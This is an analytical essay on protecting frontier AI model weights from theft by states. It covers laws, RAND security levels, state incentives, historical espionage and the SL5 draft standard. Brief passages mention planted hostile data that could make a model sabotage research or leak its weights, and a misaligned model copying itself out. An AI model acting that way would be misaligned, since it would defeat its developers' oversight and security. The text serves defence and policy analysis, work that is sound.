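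| Anthropic, July 2026: automated R&D | Any user, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 recommended, plus research into stronger security | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Level 2+ | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: full automation of AI research | Not limited to one type of actor | Level 4 | Recommendation that depends on adoption across the field |
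| OpenAI, April 2025: biological and chemical, High | Novices | OpenAI's High standard | Company commitment, adjustable |
| OpenAI, April 2025: biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not specified | Company commitment to halt development until it is, adjustable |

### What the law requires

All of these policies are voluntary, although publishing one can create legal duties for the developer. The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify which attackers that security must withstand.

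Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory must set a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include at least outside non-state attackers and insiders, plus any others it expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. A developer that expected states to target a weapons-capable model would therefore have to include those states, but the developer makes that forecast itself. The code exempts a model from these security measures if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download.

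California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The catastrophic risks the law covers include expert-level help with CBRN weapons. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of weight security and doesn't name states as attackers, so a company can comply with this part of the law by promising only to stop criminals and doing so. If it promises SL4 and falls short, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

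It therefore matters which document a company designates for legal purposes. Anthropic states that it handles requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If Calvin is right, the gap matters for theft, because a developer's most capable model may spend months in internal use before release, and a spy can steal it during that time.

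The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorized access that could lead to critical harm, including access by sophisticated actors. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act much closer to California's disclosure model. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

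The rules also differ on what a developer must report after a theft. Signatories to the EU code report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and gave it to weapons scientists, the theft might not cause any injury for years, so the developer could know of it and have no duty to report it under that provision.

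Future federal law may replace the state rules. According to thezvi, a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in 2026 would have overridden a large amount of state law. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for national legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The principles don't include a minimum standard for weight security, though lawmakers could require developers to cover theft in their risk assessments.

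## Would a state steal a model for its weapons value or for everything else it can do?

A developer that tests whether a model could help a state weapons program learns something about the damage a theft could do, but much less about whether a state will attempt one, because the weights are useful for many things besides weapons. The argument from weapons uplift, in which reaching the threshold is a sign that theft has become likely, is right only if the model's weapons value is large enough to change some state's decision about whether to steal it.

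### Two kinds of value and one decision

Let W be what a stolen model is worth to a state's CBRN weapons program and G what it is worth for everything else. Help with drones or battle planning counts towards G, because the capability thresholds do not measure it. The main parts of G are:

- **AI research.** A state could run many copies of the model as research staff, or train the stolen model further.
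- **Cyber operations.** The model could look for flaws in other countries' software, with its refusals trained away.
- **Intelligence work.** Analysts could use it to sort and translate intercepted messages. They could also study the weights for inputs that make the model misbehave, some of which might work against copies that a rival government uses.
- **Industry.** Domestic companies would get a leading model without paying to train it.
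- **Denying a rival its lead.** Theft narrows the gap, but the developer keeps its own copy, so a state that wants to slow the rival down would have to use sabotage.

In the simplest version of the decision, a state attempts the theft when

p × (W + G) > C

where p is the chance of success and C is the cost, including retaliation. Suppose a top-priority operation costs $1 billion, the top of RAND's budget for OC5, and has a 20 percent chance of success. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the victim's government finds out and retaliates in ways that cost the thief $4 billion. C is then $3 billion. The table applies these invented figures to two states.

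| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| General value (G) | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Weapons value (W) | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected net gain from general value alone | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Expected net gain from both | +$1.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |

State A would attempt the theft even if the model couldn't help with weapons, but State B would not. At these costs and odds, a state attempts the theft only if the model's total value to it exceeds $15 billion. Weapons value therefore changes the decision only when the model's general value to the state is below $15 billion and adding weapons value brings the total above it.

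State B also has a cheaper option. Suppose a routine operation costs $100 million in all and has a 2 percent chance of success. On general value alone, State B expects to gain $100 million from it, so it would spy on the developer anyway. When the model becomes useful for weapons, the top-priority operation becomes the better choice, with an expected gain of $600 million against $260 million for the routine one. For State B, weapons value therefore changes how much effort goes into the theft, which raises the security the developer needs from SL4 to SL5 on RAND's scale.

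Better security discourages both states. If it cuts the chance of success from 20 to 5 percent, a top-priority operation pays off only when the model is worth more than $60 billion to the state, even if the attack costs no more than before.

Real governments don't price these things in dollars, and a government that fears for its survival may put almost no limit on W. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistan would build one too, even if its people had to eat grass.

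The two values also differ between states. A state needs a great deal of computing power to get most of the general value, because running a national research effort on a stolen model takes far more chips than answering one weapons laboratory's questions. A poor or isolated state may therefore get most of its value from weapons, like the invented state Midland earlier, but is also less likely to have top-tier hackers. Most states that can mount OC5 operations have large economies, their own AI companies and established arsenals, so they more closely resemble State A.

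### What nuclear espionage suggests about weapons value

The best historical evidence that states will steal for weapons comes from nuclear programs. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, including the implosion method, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet program one to two years, and that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. The program still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, which stolen documents could speed up only to a limited extent.

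A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. His employer had him translate German documents on advanced centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium isotope needed for reactors and bombs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. By Khan's account, Pakistan enriched its first small amounts of uranium in 1978, while European groups had worked on the technology since the 1950s.

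That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the theft. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many countries had developed basic centrifuges with small teams and little foreign help. If he is right, Pakistan could have built a simpler machine on its own, and Khan saved it less time than the European history suggests. I have seen no estimate for Pakistan as firm as Holloway's for the Soviet Union.

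Fuchs approached Soviet intelligence himself, and Khan wrote to Bhutto to offer his services. Because both men volunteered, neither government had to break through the target's defenses, so a country with modest spying resources could get what it wanted. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, an example of the onward transfer discussed earlier as a possibility.

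The governments involved faced little punishment for the thefts themselves. Britain imprisoned Fuchs, but the Soviet Union faced no comparable penalty. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment program and restored it within about two years, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If states expect similar treatment today, the retaliation cost in the table is too high and more of them would find an attempt worthwhile.

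Thefts of nuclear technology are a weak guide to why a state would steal a general-purpose model. A bomb design has almost no use except in making bombs, so the Soviet Union's motive for stealing one was clear. Centrifuges also make reactor fuel, but there was little doubt that Pakistan wanted them for weapons. A model is useful to almost every ministry, so its theft would not show which use the state had in mind.

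The stolen designs also gave each program a tested answer to a known engineering problem. A model's advice may be wrong or no better than what the program's scientists already know, and they would have to check it. The precedents therefore show that governments will steal to advance a weapons program, but they do not show that a model would be worth as much as a working design.

### What the Linwei Ding case shows about general value

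The best-documented theft of AI secrets had no visible connection with CBRN weapons. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The material described Google's specialised AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This technology is used to train and run large models, but Ding did not take any model's weights.

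While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's economic espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, which prosecutors had to prove. He left the trade-secret convictions in place.

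Timing seems to have mattered. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's order, in which the question is what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the prosecution's most direct evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from late 2023, when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

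On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

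In October, the US government also sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. The State Department said one of them, the startup incubator MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures", the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Here too, the penalties fell on a person and companies rather than a government.

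The case shows that someone found AI technology worth stealing in 2022, before any developer had reported a model near a state-level weapons threshold. It is weaker evidence about states because, as the verdict now stands, a court has found that Ding stole trade secrets but not that he did so for China's government. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, written before the August ruling, uses his espionage conviction to support its claim that Beijing directs a national strategy of theft. The conviction no longer supports that claim unless the government wins its appeal. The article also promotes a secure communications platform from its authors' own company.

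### Why strategists expect states to want the whole model

Writers on AI strategy mostly see theft as dangerous because of a model's general value, rather than its value for weapons alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the weights to worry about most are those of a model that can automate AI research. A rival that stole such a model just as AI progress was about to accelerate could immediately use it to speed up its own research, even if it had been far behind. He also expected advanced AI to produce new weapons of mass destruction, but as one part of a much wider military and economic advantage.

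Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang separate the two motives more clearly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They treat keeping AI from terrorists and other rogue actors largely as a problem of weapons of mass destruction. Among leading states, their main concern is that one country could dominate the others, and they propose deterring this by threatening sabotage. In their account, a leading state has reason to act against a rival's AI project even if the model adds nothing to its own arsenal.

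In an earlier scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a nation-state has a similar motive and steals the weights of a powerful American model because it wants the status of a global superpower. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority. The paper describes advanced AI systems in general as increasingly valuable targets. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations.

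These are arguments about what governments should want, often from people with a financial or professional interest in the subject, and not direct evidence of what a government has decided. Observed behaviour is slightly better evidence. Chinese campaigns to copy American models through their outputs focused on reasoning, agentic behaviour and specialised fine-tuning, according to a US government advisory described in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. Those are mostly general abilities, though a weapons program could use them too.

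This overlap makes W and G harder to separate in practice than in the formula. An analysis in Just Security warns that capabilities Chinese laboratories extract could reach China's military and intelligence services through its policy of military-civil fusion. A government could steal a model for its industries and later give a copy to its weapons scientists.

### The public record of weight theft

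Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks described earlier are not known to have been spy operations.

The intrusions that became public in 2026 don't change that record. In October, the startup Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems. Its human researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents got in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said that the intruders did not reach its source code or model weights and that it shut off their access the same day. An unnamed senior US official said that if a new company could do this, China might not be far behind, but breaking into business systems doesn't show that an attacker could reach the systems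 that hold the weights.

*Ciberataque a Anthropic*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Diario de Cuyo, mentions two cases at OpenAI. In July, researchers from Hacktron AI entered internal systems and received a reward for reporting it. In the other case, the FBI reportedly investigated an engineer accused of secretly recording confidential meetings. According to the article, neither case compromised a model.

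An empty public record is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a theft can easily go unnoticed or unreported. If each successful theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time. The record could be empty because states have not tried hard, have tried and failed, or have succeeded in secret, and in each case we cannot infer a motive from it.

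### What the weapons threshold measures

The states that can mount top-tier operations seem more likely to steal a model for its general capabilities than for its weapons value. They can use all of those capabilities, and they probably gain less from the model's weapons advice than a state without an arsenal would. This is a judgment about incentives, and one well-documented state theft could change it.

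If it is right, the developer faces top-tier theft attempts before its model crosses any weapons threshold, and even if it never does. Keeping the weights from those states would then require state-proof security as soon as the model's general value is high enough to attract them, so a developer that waited for a weapons threshold before building it would start late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the strongest protection for their training methods to begin planning physical facilities, personnel security and supply-chain checks now, because full implementation could take years. The same is likely true of protecting weights. An attacker who gains a foothold early, for example through a recruited employee, could also wait for a more dangerous model.

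The threshold is still informative about harm. In the earlier formula for expected damage, general value mostly affects the chances of theft (P₁ and P₂), while weapons uplift mostly affects the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe (Q) and the damage if it does (D). A model can be very likely to be targeted yet add little to any weapons program, or the reverse.

If the state is stealing the model for other reasons, the likelihood of theft no longer depends on two premises of the original argument, that the state wants help with weapons and that it couldn't get that help more easily elsewhere. Both premises still affect the harm, because if the state has no weapons program, or already has equally good help, the theft may be a commercial and strategic loss without making a CBRN attack more likely.

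A developer that expects theft therefore does not necessarily have to pay for SL5. If its model is below the weapons threshold, the expense is justified only if theft would cause some other harm, such as a sudden shift in the balance of power or the loss of a dangerous cyber tool. Google DeepMind reasoned this way when it recommended only level 2+ for cyber-capable models that states might want. The companies' thresholds for automated AI research are closer to what would attract a state like State A.

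For a state like State B, the weapons threshold does affect the likelihood of theft, since crossing it could turn a routine target into a top priority, but only if the state knows the model has crossed it. A developer that publishes the result in a risk report also informs the governments that would value the model most for weapons, so it would be safer to have the stronger security in place before publishing.

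## What would it take to stop a top-tier state?

A thief may need only one unprotected route to a model's weights, so the developer has to protect every route. A 2024 RAND report lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or an extra copy on a weaker server.

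| Category | Kinds of attack | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Software flaws, including zero-days (flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed) |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stolen, guessed or exposed passwords and keys |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or hidden backdoors in the systems that check who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes, less secure copies of the weights, weaker ways of logging in |
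| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and attempts to copy a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, signals that equipment gives off, entry to isolated networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from unauthorized entry to an armed break-in or military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, software components and vendors |
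| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruiting, pressuring or planting people, and influence over the company itself |

### How the odds change with the attacker

RAND asked experts to score each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company at SL1. For human intelligence attacks, the scores rise towards OC5, the class for a leading state's top-priority operations.

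| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation, such as an investment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation's leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Planted candidates and leverage over the organisation are two of eight attacks that RAND considers likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND's examples of planted candidates include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, who passed information about chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union. A developer that wants to stop only criminals can mostly set these eight attacks aside. But "likely infeasible" covers any chance of success up to 20 percent, so some of them might still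 work for a criminal group one time in ten.

The scores for states are also the least certain, because here too the experts disagreed about the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore understate the strongest states' abilities.

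A state may also have a method that no defender has thought of. To allow for this, RAND asks for independent layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. The benefit shrinks quickly if the layers share a weakness. For example, if one administrator can switch off four of the eight, those four offer little more protection than one against an attacker who recruits that administrator.

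### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 each add

The table shows the main additions in RAND's benchmarks. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate machines with a few defined connections | A fully isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |
| Outbound data | Limits on some kinds of research access | Hardware limits on every connection, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year | No more than 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
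| Approval | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | At least 24 hours to review changes to the code that controls access to the weights | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Suppliers | Suppliers with access to sensitive material match the developer's own security | Code audits for all hardware, and only approved software | Only in-house or exceptionally trusted suppliers |
| Buildings | At least two locked entrances or guard posts on every route in | Guards and digital systems on every route, no phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |
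| Staff | Background checks, with new screening every six months for people with access | A reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior staff and people with access |

At SL3, the developer assumes that an attacker may already have an employee's access or know of an unpatched flaw. At SL4, it stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and builds the important limits into specialised hardware. SL5 adds near-total isolation and some equipment that did not exist when RAND wrote the list.

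The security team grows as well. RAND suggests at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. By SL4, the team can veto product and network decisions, even commercially important ones.

### Fewer copies, fewer people and more approvals

Each extra copy of the weights is another target, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit anyone with access. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, at most 20 people can copy the weights and at most 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 can run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. These limits protect against dishonest employees and outsiders who take over an employee's account.

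Research becomes slower because engineers can no longer open the weights whenever they like. Many existing workflows would break the rules, including those that rely on popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally). Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A partial solution is an interface that lets researchers run calculations on the model and see the results without reading the weights, but someone has to build it and check that nobody can misuse it to extract them.

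Requiring several people to approve a change stops a single compromised employee, but not a group that includes the approvers. If an intruder uses several stolen accounts to propose and approve a malicious change overnight, the 24-hour wait at SL4 gives colleagues time to notice it. The wait also delays every legitimate change to that code by a day.

### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data works because the weights file is so large. If no more than 5 percent of its size can leave in a year, copying the whole file takes at least 20 years, even if nobody notices the theft. At SL4, hardware such as low-capacity cables enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it.

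However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a version compressed to 4 bits per weight still performs decently, and that for some model designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size. At 5 percent of the full file per year, a thief could take the useful part in two years instead of the twenty needed for the whole file, so the limit has to be much lower to give the same protection.

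The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The limits would fail if small models became dangerous, and they do little to protect training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can sometimes reveal these methods in a short conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen.

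### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing does this inside a sealed area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. RAND wants this area to hold the decryption key, run only code that auditors have approved, and release only the model's answers. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server would see encrypted data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for weight security. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for production use, and the versions on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

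In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on a sealed area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip does not control its own isolation. Vendors of commercial products still did not commit to stopping physical attacks. The products also could not prevent someone from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

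Thiergart and colleagues consider two fixes promising. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, lets the AI chip control access to its own memory and checks that operations run in an approved order. The other fix is for the developer to restrict the chip to a small set of larger programs that the developer has verified as safe, both alone and in combination. The developer could do this without waiting for chip makers, but its engineers would have to build a more complex system.

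The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 paper ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given security property) ninth. All three therefore still needed substantial work two years after RAND's report.

### Isolated networks, suppliers, buildings and staff

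A fully isolated network has no connection to the outside world, which blocks ordinary remote attacks. RAND still lists access to isolated networks among its 38 kinds of attack, so these networks also need guards and inspections. Researchers have to work on site, and every software library or dataset has to pass checks before they can use it.

Those checks matter because a supplier can be secretly working for an intelligence agency. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to secret information from dozens of countries that used its products. At SL4, RAND wants audits of the code in all hardware, and identifies network cards and GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) as particularly large gaps. It also expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software.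 A developer would have to either do a great deal of work to secure them or write its own.

Equipment gives off signals while it works, and a nearby attacker may be able to recover information from them. Shielded buildings weaken these signals. For the machines that hold the weights, Thiergart and colleagues require enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The surrounding rooms can have no wireless devices, cameras or video calls, and almost no windows. A company can build such rooms with known methods, but it has to plan them before construction, and many researchers would find them unpleasant to work in.

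Personnel vetting makes it harder for a state to plant or recruit an employee. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken information. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Vetting cannot rely on loyalty alone, because a recruiter can hide which government is behind a request, and employees may believe they are helping a good cause. Strict vetting also slows hiring and intrudes on employees' private lives.

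### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes government specialists, data-centre companies and engineers from AI developers. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Google Cloud's now-former security chief, among others, though the acknowledgment does not imply endorsement.

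The first draft, version 0.1, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the catalogue's controls and adds guidance or specific values. The draft has 43 control entries in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. A separate chapter covers building requirements that have no direct equivalent in the catalogue.

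The draft covers only measures with long lead times. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, a shielded data centre takes years to plan and build, and a company needs time to develop a vetting program. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The design places all SL5 work on an isolated network, which can span several buildings. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the protected weights and run only tested and signed code. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but they can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network, where AI agents can also run experiments in confined environments. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, and developers can stay within that limit by sending out only a model's final answer, without its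 intermediate reasoning.

This design could make it very difficult to train one model across several sites, because each enclave has to fit inside one facility and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible or need very different methods.

A developer that met all 43 entries would still not reach SL5. The draft leaves out most controls from existing high-security frameworks, though later versions are meant to cover them by building on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6. It has no measures specifically for a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, sets no numerical limits on outbound data, and leaves the details of vetting to a separate document. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and lists the question of whether this provides meaningful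 assurance as open.

### Why RAND called SL5 "currently not possible"

RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several items on its SL5 list still had to be developed. RAND says it avoided solutions that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so its judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" was mainly about equipment that nobody had built.

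The most important missing item was a device for running models, based on the hardware security module. Companies that issue the internet's security certificates keep their most valuable cryptographic keys inside these tamper-resistant modules, and the keys never leave, even when in use. RAND wanted a similar device that would hold a model's weights, answer requests and allow limited further training. It considered this far more robust than its other proposals but knew of no existing example.

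Weights are much harder to protect this way than keys. A key is tiny and is used in a few fixed calculations, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes and runs across many chips that have to exchange data quickly. Researchers also want to change how a model trains, and each added option could create a new way to extract the weights. RAND left open how to prevent extraction through training or the model's answers, so its claim to have avoided novel research seems too generous, at least for this device.

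RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to complete the list. Government agencies know how to design tamper-proof enclosures and top-secret facilities, and they can recommend trusted suppliers and provide counterintelligence support. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some of the strongest equipment is also available only to governments and their contractors. This includes encryption devices that the US National Security Agency certifies for classified work and chips from a government program of trusted manufacturers.

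Planning had improved by March 2026, since developers had a draft standard and a target date. But Thiergart and colleagues still listed as an open question whether suitable AI chips would be available in time. The next section covers whether any developer has come close in practice.

### Which obstacles money can remove

Developers already know how to do much of what is on the list, such as hiring guards, building shielded rooms, banning phones and requiring two signatures, but these measures are expensive or inconvenient. The experts disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. For a developer in a close race, slower research may be a bigger loss than the money spent on construction.

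Developing better chips mostly takes time and cooperation from manufacturers. Ascend-CC suggests that an AI chip can control its own isolation, but moving from a research design to mass production takes years. A developer cannot speed this up much by spending more on its own security team, but one or more large customers could press chip makers to include such isolation features.

The law limits how thoroughly companies can vet their staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the US government's background form for security clearances, using only sources companies can lawfully access. They doubt private vetting is sufficient against top-tier states, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. Laws in California and Illinois restrict how closely companies can monitor staff, and companies lack an agreed way to screen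 foreign employees to an equivalent standard.

Three technical problems are still open research questions:

- **Hostile data.** An attacker could plant material in training data, code or requests that makes a model sabotage research or help to leak weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider existing detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers and think the field needs breakthroughs.
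- **Leaks from permitted operations.** Developers need assurance that nobody can extract the weights through a series of operations that are each harmless, while researchers still have enough freedom to train and study the model.
- **Long-distance links.** Experts do not know whether a connection between distant sites can withstand a top-tier state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

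A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving up capabilities. If it uses a single site, it doesn't need long-distance links, and if it allows only a few fixed operations, it has fewer combinations to check. Accepting less outside data also reduces its exposure to hostile data, but a public service has to accept requests from strangers.

### One model with ten million users

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would fill a 2-terabyte file. If ten million people used it every day and each received 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the service would send out 80 GB a day at roughly four bytes per token.

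RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 percent a year allows this model 100 GB of output, which the service would produce in 30 hours. It would reach the SL5 limit of 50 GB a month in 15 hours. Compressing the text might make these periods three or four times as long, but the service would still far exceed both limits.

Raising the limit to fit the service would remove most of the protection it provides. A copy of the weights compressed to 4 bits each is 500 GB. Sending it out would take just over six days over a connection that can carry 80 GB a day, but five years under a limit of 100 GB a year. The developer could divide the service among about 300 separate installations, each with its own limit, but every installation would hold the same weights, and 300 copies are much harder to guard than three. An attacker who got into many of them could combine what each one leaked.

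Internal use fits within the SL4 limit much more easily. If 2,000 employees each received 20,000 tokens a day, the model would send out about 58 GB a year. AI agents that run experiments around the clock would produce far more, which is one reason to keep the most data-intensive work inside the enclave.

Screening incoming requests also causes problems. Suppose each of the ten million users sends ten requests a day and automatic screening flags one in a thousand as possibly hostile. Checking those 100,000 flagged requests at one minute each would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and customers whose requests were flagged would have to wait. Thiergart and colleagues would let reviewers check only a sample, but they designed their screening for data entering a closed research network, not for a public chat service.

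Several other SL5 measures conflict with running a public service. RAND recommends putting security ahead of availability, so engineers could not connect outside equipment to fix an urgent fault even if millions of users were waiting. Random delays on external connections would make it harder for attackers to learn about the weights from response times, but would also slow the service. Standard cloud hosting probably fails even SL4, so the developer would need its own protected sites or a specialised provider. Armed guards, vetted staff and audited suppliers would raise costs but change little for customers.

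RAND expected public services to use its proposed weight device instead of a fully isolated network. If the device worked as intended, the weights could not leave it no matter how much text the service sent out, so the developer would have a good argument for relaxing the output limit. But SL5 as written includes every SL4 control, so the limit would still apply. RAND described its 5 percent figure as an example that needed more research.

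Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict by allowing no publicly accessible systems on the SL5 network. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They also treat the model's outputs as assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train a copy.

A model could cross a weapons threshold much earlier than that, while its developer still depends on income from customers. Until someone builds a device like the one RAND proposed, that developer could keep the dangerous model on an isolated network and offer the public a weaker one. If it puts the dangerous model online, it cannot credibly claim SL5.

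## Does any developer meet that standard today?

Almost certainly no developer meets SL5 today, because some of the equipment it needs is not yet on the market. SL4 is harder to rule out, but no leading developers are known to claim it, and outside specialists put most of them at SL3 or just below. A developer may be better protected than it discloses, since details of its defenses could help spies.

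### What Anthropic has published

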